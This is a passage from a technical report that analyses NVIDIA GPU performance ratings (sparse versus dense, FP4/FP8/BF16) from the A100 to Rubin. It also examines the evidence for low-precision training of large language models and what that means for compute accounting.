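Sparsity therefore makes sense mainly at a chip's lowest precision, which is FP8 on the H100 and NVFP4 on Blackwell. NVIDIA made the sparsity pattern stricter for NVFP4. In each group of eight weights, Blackwell's sparse FP4 mode keeps two of the four neighbouring pairs, so it cannot keep a large weight without also keeping its neighbour. On normally distributed data, this pattern loses about 1.5 times as much of the sum of squares as 2:4 does. Qin retrained a model for this pattern on 1 billion tokens, and it solved 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for dense NVFP4. Converting Sparse-Llama to the new pattern also failed because the conversion discards a third of its trained weights.

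Software support has shrunk as well. In 2026, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and its companion LLM Compressor dropped 2:4 support because few people used it. But hardware support is still spreading, and Lee and colleagues list AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA chips among those with 2:4 modes.

No developer appears to have published evidence of training or serving a frontier model with 2:4 sparsity. One may have done so without disclosing it, since the leading companies publish little about how they serve their models. But a company that served a sparse model would have had to retrain it or accept lower accuracy, and the public tools for sparse models are disappearing.

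Researchers have also tried applying the pattern to activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, used squared ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. In a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens, 84–98% of the feed-forward activations were zero, and they reported no loss of accuracy from using 2:4 hardware on them. If the zeros fell independently, only about 1.4% of groups of four would have more than two non-zero values even at the 84% end, so the chip would rarely have to discard anything. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) extends the idea to pre-training and identifies six matrix multiplications in the feed-forward layers, counting both the forward and backward passes, that the hardware could speed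 up. However, developers have to choose the activation function before training, so this method does not help with most existing models.

### Rubin's 50 and 35 PFLOP/s

NVIDIA rates Rubin at 50 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 inference" and 35 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 training", both in the same 4-bit format. In the launch article *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, Aubrey, a marketing director at NVIDIA, credited the higher figure to "adaptive compression", and the footnote read only "Transformer Engine compute". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* labels it "with sparsity". The rating names mention neither compression nor sparsity, and could be read to mean that the chip multiplies faster when it runs a model than when it trains one.

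NVIDIA's product page for Rubin systems footnotes the 50 PFLOP/s rating as "Sparse specification" and the 35 PFLOP/s rating, along with the FP8 and BF16 ratings, as "Dense specification". So the 35 PFLOP/s figure also applies to running models when the chip does not use sparsity.

NVIDIA also uses the larger figure in its totals. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs is advertised at 3,600 PFLOP/s for inference, but its dense rating is 2,520 PFLOP/s. A data centre with 40,000 of these GPUs has 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s by the sparse rating and 1.4 × 10^21 by the dense one. A quota of one million PFLOP/s would allow 20,000 Rubin GPUs by the sparse rating and about 28,600 by the dense one. The US export-control score avoids this ambiguity by counting only dense operations.

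The old rule of doubling the normal rate of 35 PFLOP/s would have given 70 PFLOP/s. Neither the product page nor NVIDIA's technical description of the chip explains why the figure is 50. NVIDIA may be assuming a mix of work. If 60% of the operations ran at double speed and the rest at normal speed, the average would be 35 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 2) = 50 PFLOP/s. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the rating depends on an assumed workload, and a regulator could not check it from the number of cores and the clock speed alone.

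Adaptive compression still uses the 2:4 format, but the chip can create the zeros while the model runs. NVIDIA documents this for attention, in which the model scores each token against every token in its context. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model uses these shares to average information from the other tokens. Rubin computes all the scores densely, but when it loads them for the next step, it keeps only some of them in 2:4 form and records their positions. Softmax and the multiplication that follows use only the kept scores. The weights don't have to be pruned or retrained.

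The method works well only if two scores in each group of four matter much more than the others. In a group with scores of 8, 2, 1 and 7, softmax gives the 8 and the 7 about 99.8% of the total, so dropping the other two makes almost no difference. With scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7, the two dropped scores would have held 35%, and with four equal scores they would have held half. The method therefore suits rows whose few important tokens are spread far apart better than rows where neighbouring tokens all matter. The gain also depends on arithmetic being the bottleneck, which it often is in prefill but seldom in decode.

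Qin tried the same selection in software on two 8-billion-weight models, keeping the two largest of every four attention scores. Compared with dense low-precision formats, this sometimes helped the models find information in long texts but never significantly improved their GSM8K results. Selecting and packing the attention scores took so long that attention ran at about half the dense speed. Rubin selects and packs them in hardware as it loads the data, which could remove much of the delay.

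According to ServeTheHome's live report *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA said that Rubin skips near-zero values in the feed-forward layers as well as in attention, that users turn sparsity on with a software flag, and that most models need no fine-tuning. Rubin's 2:4 pattern for NVFP4 is also more flexible than Blackwell's pairs. But when Qin simulated an ordinary 2:4 pattern on the NVFP4 weights of Llama-3.1-8B without retraining, the model's GSM8K score fell from 46% to 2%. NVIDIA's claim and Qin's result could both be true if Rubin prunes only values that are close to zero. The speed-up would then vary from model to model and could fall well short of the rating.

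The evidence that sparse models stay accurate comes from NVIDIA, which showed benchmark results in which they closely tracked dense models, and a pair of nearly identical images, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". NVIDIA has also published speed measurements on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, in which Rubin systems processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) lists techniques behind such gains, including 4-bit weights and separate chips for prefill and decode, but does not list sparsity.

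## How much of the headline growth comes from formats and sparsity?

On 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA's Rubin is about 4 times as fast as the H100, which is four years older. The 50 PFLOP/s that NVIDIA advertises for Rubin is about 51 times the H100's 16-bit speed of 0.99 PFLOP/s. The remaining factor of 12.5 comes from counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, and from counting multiplications that the chip skips.

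### Dense ratings from the A100 to Rubin

NVIDIA publishes ratings for single chips, eight-chip boards and whole racks, mixing dense and sparse figures. On its HGX page, NVIDIA rates a board of eight B200s, the first Blackwell chip, at 36 PFLOP/s in BF16, with a footnote that this includes sparsity. One chip's dense rating is therefore 36 / 8 / 2 = 2.25 PFLOP/s. The FP4 row of the same table gives both sparse and dense figures, so halving every number would give the wrong dense FP4 rating. By contrast, in the Rubin datasheet that NVIDIA published in June 2026, only the 50 PFLOP/s figure is sparse.

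The table converts the ratings to PFLOP/s per chip. The A100 row comes from NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet*. The rows for the B200 and its successor, the B300, use the versions in NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 and GB300 racks. The HGX versions have ratings 10% lower.

| Chip | FP16/BF16, dense | FP8, dense | FP4, dense | INT8, dense | Highest advertised floating-point rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.312 | – | – | 0.624 | 0.624 (FP16, sparse) |
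| H100 | 0.989 | 1.979 | – | 1.979 | 3.958 (FP8, sparse) |
| B200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 (FP4, sparse) |
| B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 0.17 | 20 (FP4, sparse) |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 0.25 | 50 (FP4, sparse) |

The A100 also has a 4-bit integer mode, with a sparse rating of 2.496 PFLOP/s, eight times its dense BF16 speed, so large gaps between one chip's ratings predate FP4. Google's TPUv7 reaches roughly 4.6 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, about 2.3 times the H100's dense 8-bit speed and a little below the B200's.

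### Splitting the growth into three factors

The increase from the H100's dense BF16 speed to Rubin's advertised rating is the product of three ratios: Rubin's BF16 speed to the H100's, Rubin's dense FP4 speed to its BF16 speed, and Rubin's sparse FP4 rating to its dense one.

(4 / 0.989) × (35 / 4) × (50 / 35) = 4.04 × 8.75 × 1.43 ≈ 50.6

The same calculation works for the other chips:

| From dense FP16 on | To the top rating of | Same format | Shorter format | Sparsity | Total |
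|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | H100 | 3.2× | 2× | 2× | 12.7× |
| H100 | B200 | 2.5× | 4× | 2× | 20.2× |
| H100 | B300 | 2.5× | 6× | 1.33× | 20.2× |
| H100 | Rubin | 4.0× | 8.75× | 1.43× | 50.6× |

The B200 and B300 have the same total, although the B300's dense FP4 rating is 15 PFLOP/s and the B200's is 10. Both chips have a sparse FP4 rating of 20 PFLOP/s, so the usual doubling for sparsity does not apply to FP4 on the B300. NVIDIA still uses the sparse figure to sell the DGX B300, an eight-chip server with "144 petaFLOPS of inference performance". The server's dense FP4 rating is 108 PFLOP/s.

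Comparing advertised ratings with each other gives slower growth. The H100's 3,958 TFLOP/s already includes FP8 and sparsity, so Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s is only 12.6 times as high.

The split between better hardware and shorter formats also depends on the format used as the baseline. Rubin's dense speed is 4 times the H100's at FP16 and 8.8 times at FP8, but only about an eighth of it at INT8. With FP8 as the baseline, shorter formats account for a factor of 4 instead of the 8.75 found with FP16, because the H100 doubles its speed between FP16 and FP8 and Rubin doubles its speed between FP8 and FP4. Sparsity adds a factor of 1.43 either way.

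Much of the equal-precision growth comes from larger chips. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university hardware guide. Aubrey gives 208 billion for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin. The table shows the dense ratings in PFLOP/s per 100 billion transistors.

| Format | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16/BF16 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
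| FP8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| FP4 | – | 4.8 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

Speed per transistor at 16 bits has not improved since 2022. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 in FP16 because it has 4.2 times as many transistors. At FP8 and FP4, speed per transistor roughly doubled from the B200 to Rubin. Transistor counts are a rough measure, since they include memory and communication circuits, but they suggest that NVIDIA's recent design gains have been almost entirely in formats shorter than 16 bits.

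### The ratio between formats keeps changing

Some chips don't double their speed with each halving of the bits, so a regulator can't measure one format and calculate the rest. The B200 does double its speed at each step from FP16 to FP4. On the B300, however, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8. On Rubin, FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as FP16, and FP4 is twice as fast as FP8.

According to NVIDIA, part of Rubin's jump comes from tensor cores that handle dot products twice as long as before. In one NVIDIA example, a matrix multiplication that takes four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. The change seems to have done little for 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists 896 tensor cores for Rubin and 640 for the B300, so by the chips' ratings, each Rubin core is 2.5 times as fast as a B300 core in FP8 but only 1.14 times as fast in FP16.

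Speed in some formats can also fall from one chip to the next. NVIDIA gave the B300 its extra FP4 speed "at the cost of INT8 and FP64 performance" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*). Dense INT8 fell from 5 PFLOP/s on the B200 to about 0.17, and FP64 from 40 TFLOP/s to about 1.4. Rubin raised FP64 to 33 TFLOP/s but INT8 to only 0.25 PFLOP/s. A rule that counted "8-bit operations" would score Rubin 70 times higher using FP8 than using INT8.

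The comparison table in the same Tom's Hardware article mixes dense and sparse ratings. It gives FP8 as 4.5 PFLOP/s for the B200, which is the dense rating of the HGX version, and 10 for the B300, which is the sparse rating of the rack version. The 2.2-fold difference is not a real gain, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that FP8 speed did not change between the two chips.

### "Five times Blackwell"

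NVIDIA introduced Rubin as up to 5 times as fast as Blackwell for inference (running a model) and 3.5 times as fast for training. These multiples come from ratings shown in Aubrey's table, which lists Blackwell at 10 PFLOP/s for both and Rubin at 50 for inference and 35 for training. Rubin's 50 is a sparse rating, but Blackwell's 10 is a dense one. The table omits Blackwell's sparse rating of 20 PFLOP/s.

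The press repeated the claim in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported five times the inference performance of Blackwell and mentioned the compression feature. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin architecture to power AI agents* gave the same ratio but did not mention compression or number formats.

Other ways of comparing the same chips give very different answers:

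| Comparison | Rubin vs B200 | Rubin vs B300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse Rubin vs dense Blackwell | 5.0× | 3.3× |
| FP4, both dense | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| FP4, both sparse | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| FP8, both dense | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| FP16, both dense | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| INT8, both dense | 0.05× | 1.5× |

The fivefold figure is defensible if customers run Blackwell dense, because sparsity there requires retraining, and run Rubin with compression. Comparing 50 with 10 then reflects how people use the two chips, but only if compression delivers its full rated gain. On jobs where compression gives no gain, Rubin's advantage in peak FP4 speed is 3.5-fold, so fivefold is the top of a range. The range is lower against the B300, another Blackwell chip that was already on sale.

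One chart on NVIDIA's HGX page projects 10 times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from the B200, and NVIDIA discloses in a note under it that the comparison uses sparse NVFP4 for Rubin and dense NVFP4 for the B200. The page also lists Rubin's NVFP4 training speed as 4 times the B200's instead of 3.5 times, because the HGX version of the B200 performs 9 PFLOP/s, not 10.

### Exaflops in a single rack

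On its product page, NVIDIA calls the GB200 rack "an exascale computer in a single rack". An exaFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s. The rack reaches 1,440 PFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 720 without it, so it passes the exascale mark only if the multiplications that sparsity skips are counted. In supercomputing, "exascale" normally refers to 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which scientists use for simulations where small rounding errors add up. In FP64 the rack reaches 2.88 PFLOP/s, or 0.3% of an exaFLOP/s.

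| Rack of 72 chips | FP4, sparse (exaFLOP/s) | FP4, dense (exaFLOP/s) | FP64 (exaFLOP/s) | Racks needed for one FP64 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.0029 | about 350 |
| GB300 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 3.6 | 2.52 | 0.0024 | about 420 |

An FP64 multiplication takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products, while an FP4 multiplication takes 4. So a rack with 3.6 exaFLOP/s in FP4 does far less work per operation than a supercomputer with 3.6 exaFLOP/s in FP64, though most of the rack's buyers have no use for 64-bit arithmetic.

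NVIDIA also quotes a higher FP64 figure for Rubin, 14.4 PFLOP/s per rack, so about 70 racks would make up one exaFLOP/s. The tensor cores achieve the higher figure by building each 64-bit matrix multiplication from several low-precision passes. Aubrey notes that many simulations depend on other kinds of calculation, which run on the general-purpose cores. The FP64 rate of those cores has barely changed, from 34 TFLOP/s on the H100 to 33 on Rubin.

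Claims about long-run growth are even harder to interpret. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* does not identify the machine or number format used for the 2016 baseline. The article's ratings for a single Rubin chip range from 0.033 PFLOP/s in FP64 to 50 PFLOP/s in NVFP4, so they differ by about 1,500-fold before any comparison with 2016.

### What users gain from shorter formats

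NVIDIA justifies quoting 4-bit speeds by arguing that customers do real work in 4-bit formats. Its best evidence comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times systems on fixed tasks. The benchmark's closed division rejects results that miss an accuracy target. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 B300 chips using NVFP4 finished the training task for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, in 64.6 minutes. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 B200 chips using FP8 in the previous round.

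The B200 and B300 have the same FP16 and FP8 ratings, so a count based on either format would have missed this gain. The gain was much smaller than the threefold difference between the B300's FP4 rating and the B200's FP8 rating. Some of it may not come from the format, since the B300 also has more memory and power and is faster at softmax, and NVIDIA had an extra round to improve its software.

Evidence from running models points the same way, but its causes are harder to separate. NVIDIA's H100 page cites April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which running the open model GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. This 4.5-fold saving is much larger than the 2.5-fold gain in FP16 speed and close to the fivefold gap between the H100's FP8 rating and the B200's FP4 rating. But the B200 ran NVIDIA's own serving software while the H100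 ran vLLM, and the cost per token also depends on the price of each chip. The image-model company Black Forest Labs reported a 6.3-fold speed-up on one B200 from NVFP4 combined with three software techniques, so the share due to NVFP4 is unknown.

NVIDIA's projections for training on Rubin also fit the low-precision ratings better than the 16-bit ones. The company expects a Rubin system to need a quarter as many chips as a GB200 system to train a model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens in a month. That fourfold gain per chip is close to the 3.5-fold difference in dense FP8 and FP4 speed, and far above the 1.6-fold difference in FP16. The projection is weaker evidence than the MLPerf result because it comes from the seller.

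Shorter formats also help where FLOP/s matter little. In decode for a single user, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to about 209 tokens a second on a BF16 model with 8 billion weights. NVFP4 shrinks the model from 16 GB to 4.5 GB, and Rubin's 22 TB/s of bandwidth raises the limit to about 4,900 tokens a second. Of this 23-fold increase, faster memory contributes a factor of 6.6 and the smaller format a factor of 3.6. None of the increase depends on Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s. An H100 could get the 3.6-fold gain from NVFP4 without any FP4 hardware, by converting each weight to a longer format after fetching it.

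## Which precisions are used to train frontier models?

Developers train large models in several precisions at once. BF16 was the usual format for matrix multiplications until about 2024, and FP8 has been replacing it since. In 2026 NVIDIA trained a 550-billion-weight model with 4-bit arithmetic in many of its layers, but did part of the work in 16 and 32 bits. Those slower operations can take more than half of a chip's time even when they are a small share of all operations, so a chip may train at less than half of its FP4 rating.

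### What a training step computes

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The loss measures how poor the predictions were. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a given number in the model were slightly larger. The optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

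A layer that multiplies inputs by weights needs three matrix multiplications per step:

| Pass | Multiplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | inputs × weights | outputs for the next layer |
| Backward | output gradients × weights | gradients for the layer before |
| Backward | output gradients × inputs | gradients for the weights |

Each of the three takes the same number of MACs, so training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. The weight update takes only a few operations per weight, however long the text is, so developers can do it in high precision with almost no loss of speed.

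Developers keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 because each update is tiny. Suppose a weight of 1.0 should grow by 0.00025 per step. The next BF16 value above 1 is 1.0078, and anything less than halfway there rounds back to 1, so a weight stored only in BF16 would never change. In FP32, the next value above 1 is 1.00000012, which is fine enough to record each update. The optimiser updates the master copy, and the chip makes a fresh rounded copy for the multiplications. After 16 steps, the BF16 copy moves up to 1.0078. An FP4 copy with a scale of 1 would stay at 1 for about 1,000 steps and then jump to 1.5.

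"Training in FP4" describes the inputs to the matrix multiplications and little else. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model trained with NVIDIA's software. The model's weights are in BF16, and the master weights, the optimiser's running averages and the gradient sums are in FP32. The chip converts numbers to 4 bits just before it multiplies them.

### Why gradients are the hardest part to shrink

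A model can partly adapt to rounded weights because it learns while using them. It can't adapt in the same way to errors in the gradients, which determine how its weights change. Random gradient errors mostly cancel over many steps, but errors that are always in the same direction add up.

Rounding to the nearest value can produce errors that don't cancel out. The smallest positive FP4 value is 0.5, so any scaled gradient below 0.25 in size becomes zero. A thousand gradients of 0.1 should add up to 100, but after rounding they add up to 0. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. It rounds 0.1 to 0.5 20% of the time and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1 and the thousand gradients add up to about 100, give or take 6. Each result is less accurate than with ordinary rounding, so NVIDIA's recipe in *Pretraining Large Language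 Models with NVFP4* uses stochastic rounding only for gradients and rounds weights and inputs to the nearest value.

Outliers are another problem, because one large number in a block forces a large scale on all its neighbours. NVIDIA spreads outliers out with a random Hadamard transform, a kind of rotation that replaces each number in a group with a sum or difference of all of them. For a group of four, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which needs only half the scale. The rotation does not change the result of the multiplication if the chip applies it to both sides. With G for the output gradients, X for the inputs and H for the rotation:

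(H G)ᵀ (H X) = Gᵀ (Hᵀ H) X = Gᵀ X

This works because Hᵀ H leaves every number unchanged. The same rotation would also turn (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0), creating an outlier. Flipping some signs at random beforehand makes this unlikely.

The weights also cause a problem because the backward pass swaps their rows and columns. If the chip scales them separately for each pass, the rounded weights differ, and the backward pass computes gradients for a slightly different model. NVIDIA's recipe gives each 16 × 16 tile of weights one scale, so both passes can use the same rounded weights. To test the recipe, NVIDIA resumed training a 12-billion-weight model from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens and removed one technique at a time. The loss got worse each time.

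Low precision can cause problems even when chips are only adding gradients. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its 550-billion-weight model, describes a training run whose loss suddenly rose after about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had switched from FP32 to BF16 for summing the output layer's gradients, to speed up communication between chips. The model had two extra prediction modules that each counted for only 5% in the loss, and their contributions were too small to register in a BF16 sum. Training recovered after NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32 sums. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses both formats for the gradients of its expert layers, which are described below. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its chips send these gradients to each other in BF16, with stochastic rounding, and then add them in FP32.

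### From BF16 to FP8

The H100 introduced FP8 tensor cores in 2022, and DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, showed that a leading model could use them in training. According to *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), most of that model's weight layers used FP8 for all three multiplications, while the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, normalisation and attention stayed in higher precision. Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, also used FP8 for most of its weight layers, and after 900 billion tokens its loss was within 0.25% of that of a BF16 run.

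Adoption was slower than these examples suggest. In 2025, three years after the H100's launch, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* described 8-bit training as still in early adoption, with most models trained in 16-bit formats. It cites Epoch AI's finding that new number formats have taken three to four years to spread widely. If FP4 followed the same pattern from Blackwell's arrival in 2025, it would become common in 2028 or 2029.

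Attention is one reason FP8 has not fully replaced higher-precision formats in training. Tang and colleagues trained a 1.67-billion-weight model on 30 billion tokens with FP8 in its attention calculations, and its final validation loss was 1.90, compared with 1.42 for BF16. As a shortcut in the backward pass, the software reused an output computed from differently rounded numbers. Gradients that should have summed to zero therefore did not, and the error built up over thousands of steps. The damage was modest in a model with 569 million weights, so a test on a small model could have missed it. Using consistently rounded numbers in this calculation brought the FP8 loss down to 1.42. Tang and colleagues have not yet shown that their method makes a whole training run faster.

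### Training in 4 bits

In its first long test of 4-bit training, NVIDIA used its NVFP4 format to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. It kept 16% of the weight layers in BF16 and compared the result with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for FP8. It did better on school mathematics and worse on programming, where its average fell from 59.5 to 56.7. The test simulated NVFP4 by rounding numbers to its values and then multiplying them in a longer format, so the results are evidence about accuracy but not speed.

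Agrusa and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, then compared recipes on two models. The smaller has 8 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks (experts) and so uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time. Their best recipe replaced stochastic rounding of gradients with a method that is also right on average but adds less noise. Compared with NVIDIA's earlier recipe, it reduced the final loss gap to BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger.

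All of those runs kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. A short run can therefore show that a recipe fails, but not that it works.

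This weakens the best evidence for MXFP4, the open 4-bit format. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open mixture-of-experts design by OpenAI, from scratch. Their recipe addressed oscillation, in which tiny updates to a master weight near the boundary between two FP4 values make its rounded copy jump back and forth. Every 200 steps, the software finds weights whose rounded copies have moved more than four times as far as the master copies, and resets the master copies to the rounded values. This reduced the extra steps MXFP4 needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. But the team measured the loss only every 768 steps, and 5% is exactly one interval, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. The run also covered only about 2 billion tokens, and AMD's chips, like those in NVIDIA's first test, only imitated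 the 4-bit format.

The table compares the published loss gaps. The Nemotron 3 Ultra figure comes from a different method, described below.

| Model | 4-bit format | Training tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | slightly over 1.5% | FP8 |
| 8 billion weights | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 |
| 30 billion weights, mixture of experts | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 |
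| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion weights | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average | short BF16 runs |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MXFP4 | 2 billion | 0.2% | BF16 |

### The position at the end of 2026

In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. Industry experts told it that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training. Part of the reason was that most of the frontier models published recently had been trained on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, which have no FP4 mode. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips did not support 4-bit training either. OpenAI had used FP4 in training its GPT-OSS models, but mixed it with longer formats in a way that, according to IFP, meant the chip's FP8 circuits did the arithmetic.

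That same month, NVIDIA announced that it was training its Nemotron 3 models with real NVFP4 multiplications. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) covers runs of up to 25 trillion tokens. For the next model in the family, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to the higher-precision MXFP8 format after 19 trillion tokens improved the loss but not the scores on downstream tests, so NVIDIA used the version trained in NVFP4 throughout.

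Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June 2026. NVIDIA calls it the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training it knows of. A full BF16 run for comparison would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA instead continued checkpoints from 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens in BF16 for 74 billion tokens each. The 4-bit run's loss stayed within 0.4% of the loss in these branches on average. This comparison measures how much of the loss comes from rounding at that point in training, but not how good the model would have been if trained in BF16 from the start. The run diverged again at about 16 trillion tokens, and switching to BF16 did not prevent it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause. NVIDIA never found the cause and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens, earlier than planned.

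IFP's statement therefore now needs qualification. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra is similar in accuracy to leading open models such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, but NVIDIA also sells the chips whose FP4 ratings the run helps to justify. Moonshot AI used MXFP4 for the expert weights of Kimi K3, but only in post-training, the stage after the main run that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published evidence of 4-bit pretraining for their strongest models, but they disclose too little about their methods to rule it out.

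### Low precision as a loss of compute

Scaling laws offer a way to compare a faster format with a more accurate one. They predict a model's loss from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to many small training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues fitted more than 465 runs and found that lower precision acts like a smaller N, so a model trained with few bits performs like a high-precision model with fewer weights. If the compute needed for training falls in proportion to the number of bits, the best precision they found was about 7 to 8 bits, which favours FP8 over FP4.

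The Quartet papers of 2025 and 2026, some of whose authors also worked on the NVFP4 comparison, split the damage into two parts. As Agrusa and colleagues summarise the approach, rounding errors in the forward pass make the weights less efficient, and bias in the backward pass makes the data less efficient. In simplified form:

loss = A / (p × N)^α + B / (q × D)^β + E

p and q are 1 at full precision and smaller for shorter formats. If q is 0.8, the model learns as much from 1 trillion tokens as a full-precision model would from 0.8 trillion, so it needs 25% more tokens to learn the same amount.

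*Puro-2B* (2026) reports the effect of FP8 on a small model trained on consumer GPUs. Compared with BF16, FP8 raised the loss by 0.0031 to 0.0039, which is equivalent to losing 2% of the training compute. But the chips processed tokens 1.36 times as fast, so the net gain was about 1.34-fold.

FP4 degrades training more, and by a less certain amount. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-weight model in both 4-bit formats, the loss was about 1.5% higher than with BF16 for NVFP4 and 2.5% higher for MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. On this evidence, a chip that runs only MXFP4 could have about a quarter less useful training speed than a chip with the same FP4 rating that also runs NVFP4. However, the comparison favours NVIDIA's own format and predates AMD's recipe.

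The same numbers allow a rough estimate of the extra training tokens needed to close a loss gap. If each percentage point takes 36% more tokens, closing a gap of 1.2% would take about 45% more and a gap of 0.4% about 13% more. The increase is probably larger for models trained on more data, because each extra token then lowers the loss by less. However, the 12-billion-weight NVFP4 model matched FP8 on most tests despite its higher loss, so the loss gap may overstate the drop in quality that users would notice.

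The best precision also depends on the chip. The estimate of 7 to 8 bits assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed, but a B300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8. If a chipmaker raised FP4 speed further relative to FP8, 4-bit training would be worthwhile even with a greater loss of accuracy.

### The speed of a mixed-precision run

When a training run mixes formats, the time for each part depends on that format's speed. Suppose a Rubin GPU has to do 100 PFLOP of work, with 85% in FP4 and 15% in BF16. At its dense ratings of 35 and 4 PFLOP/s, the FP4 part takes 85 / 35 = 2.43 seconds and the BF16 part takes 15 / 4 = 3.75 seconds. The chip finishes in 6.18 seconds, an average of about 16 PFLOP/s:

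speed = 1 / (0.85 / 35 + 0.15 / 4) ≈ 16.2 PFLOP/s

The 15% of operations in BF16 take 61% of the time. NVIDIA suggests the sensitive layers could use MXFP8 instead. Rubin runs FP8 at 17.5 PFLOP/s, so this change would raise the average speed to 30.4 PFLOP/s. The table applies the formula to four chips, with speeds in PFLOP/s.

| Chip | All BF16 | 85% FP8, 15% BF16 | 85% FP4, 15% BF16 | 85% FP4, 15% FP8 | Highest dense floating-point rating |
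|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.7 | – | – | 1.98 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 10 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 4 | 11.6 | 16.2 | 30.4 | 35 |

Compared with an H100 that trains mostly in FP8, a Rubin GPU is worth 6.8, 9.4 or 17.7 H100s, depending on which of the three mixed recipes it uses. The gain from FP4 depends heavily on the precision of the remaining 15%. If that 15% runs in BF16, moving the main layers from FP8 to FP4 makes Rubin only 1.4 times as fast, although its FP4 rating is twice its FP8 rating. FP4 would then be a poor choice if it needed more than about 40% extra training to match FP8's accuracy.

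A BF16 share of 15% is probably too low for current models. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the attention projections, the embeddings and several other parts of the remaining layers. If 30% of the operations ran in BF16, Rubin would average 10.5 PFLOP/s, less than a third of its FP4 rating.

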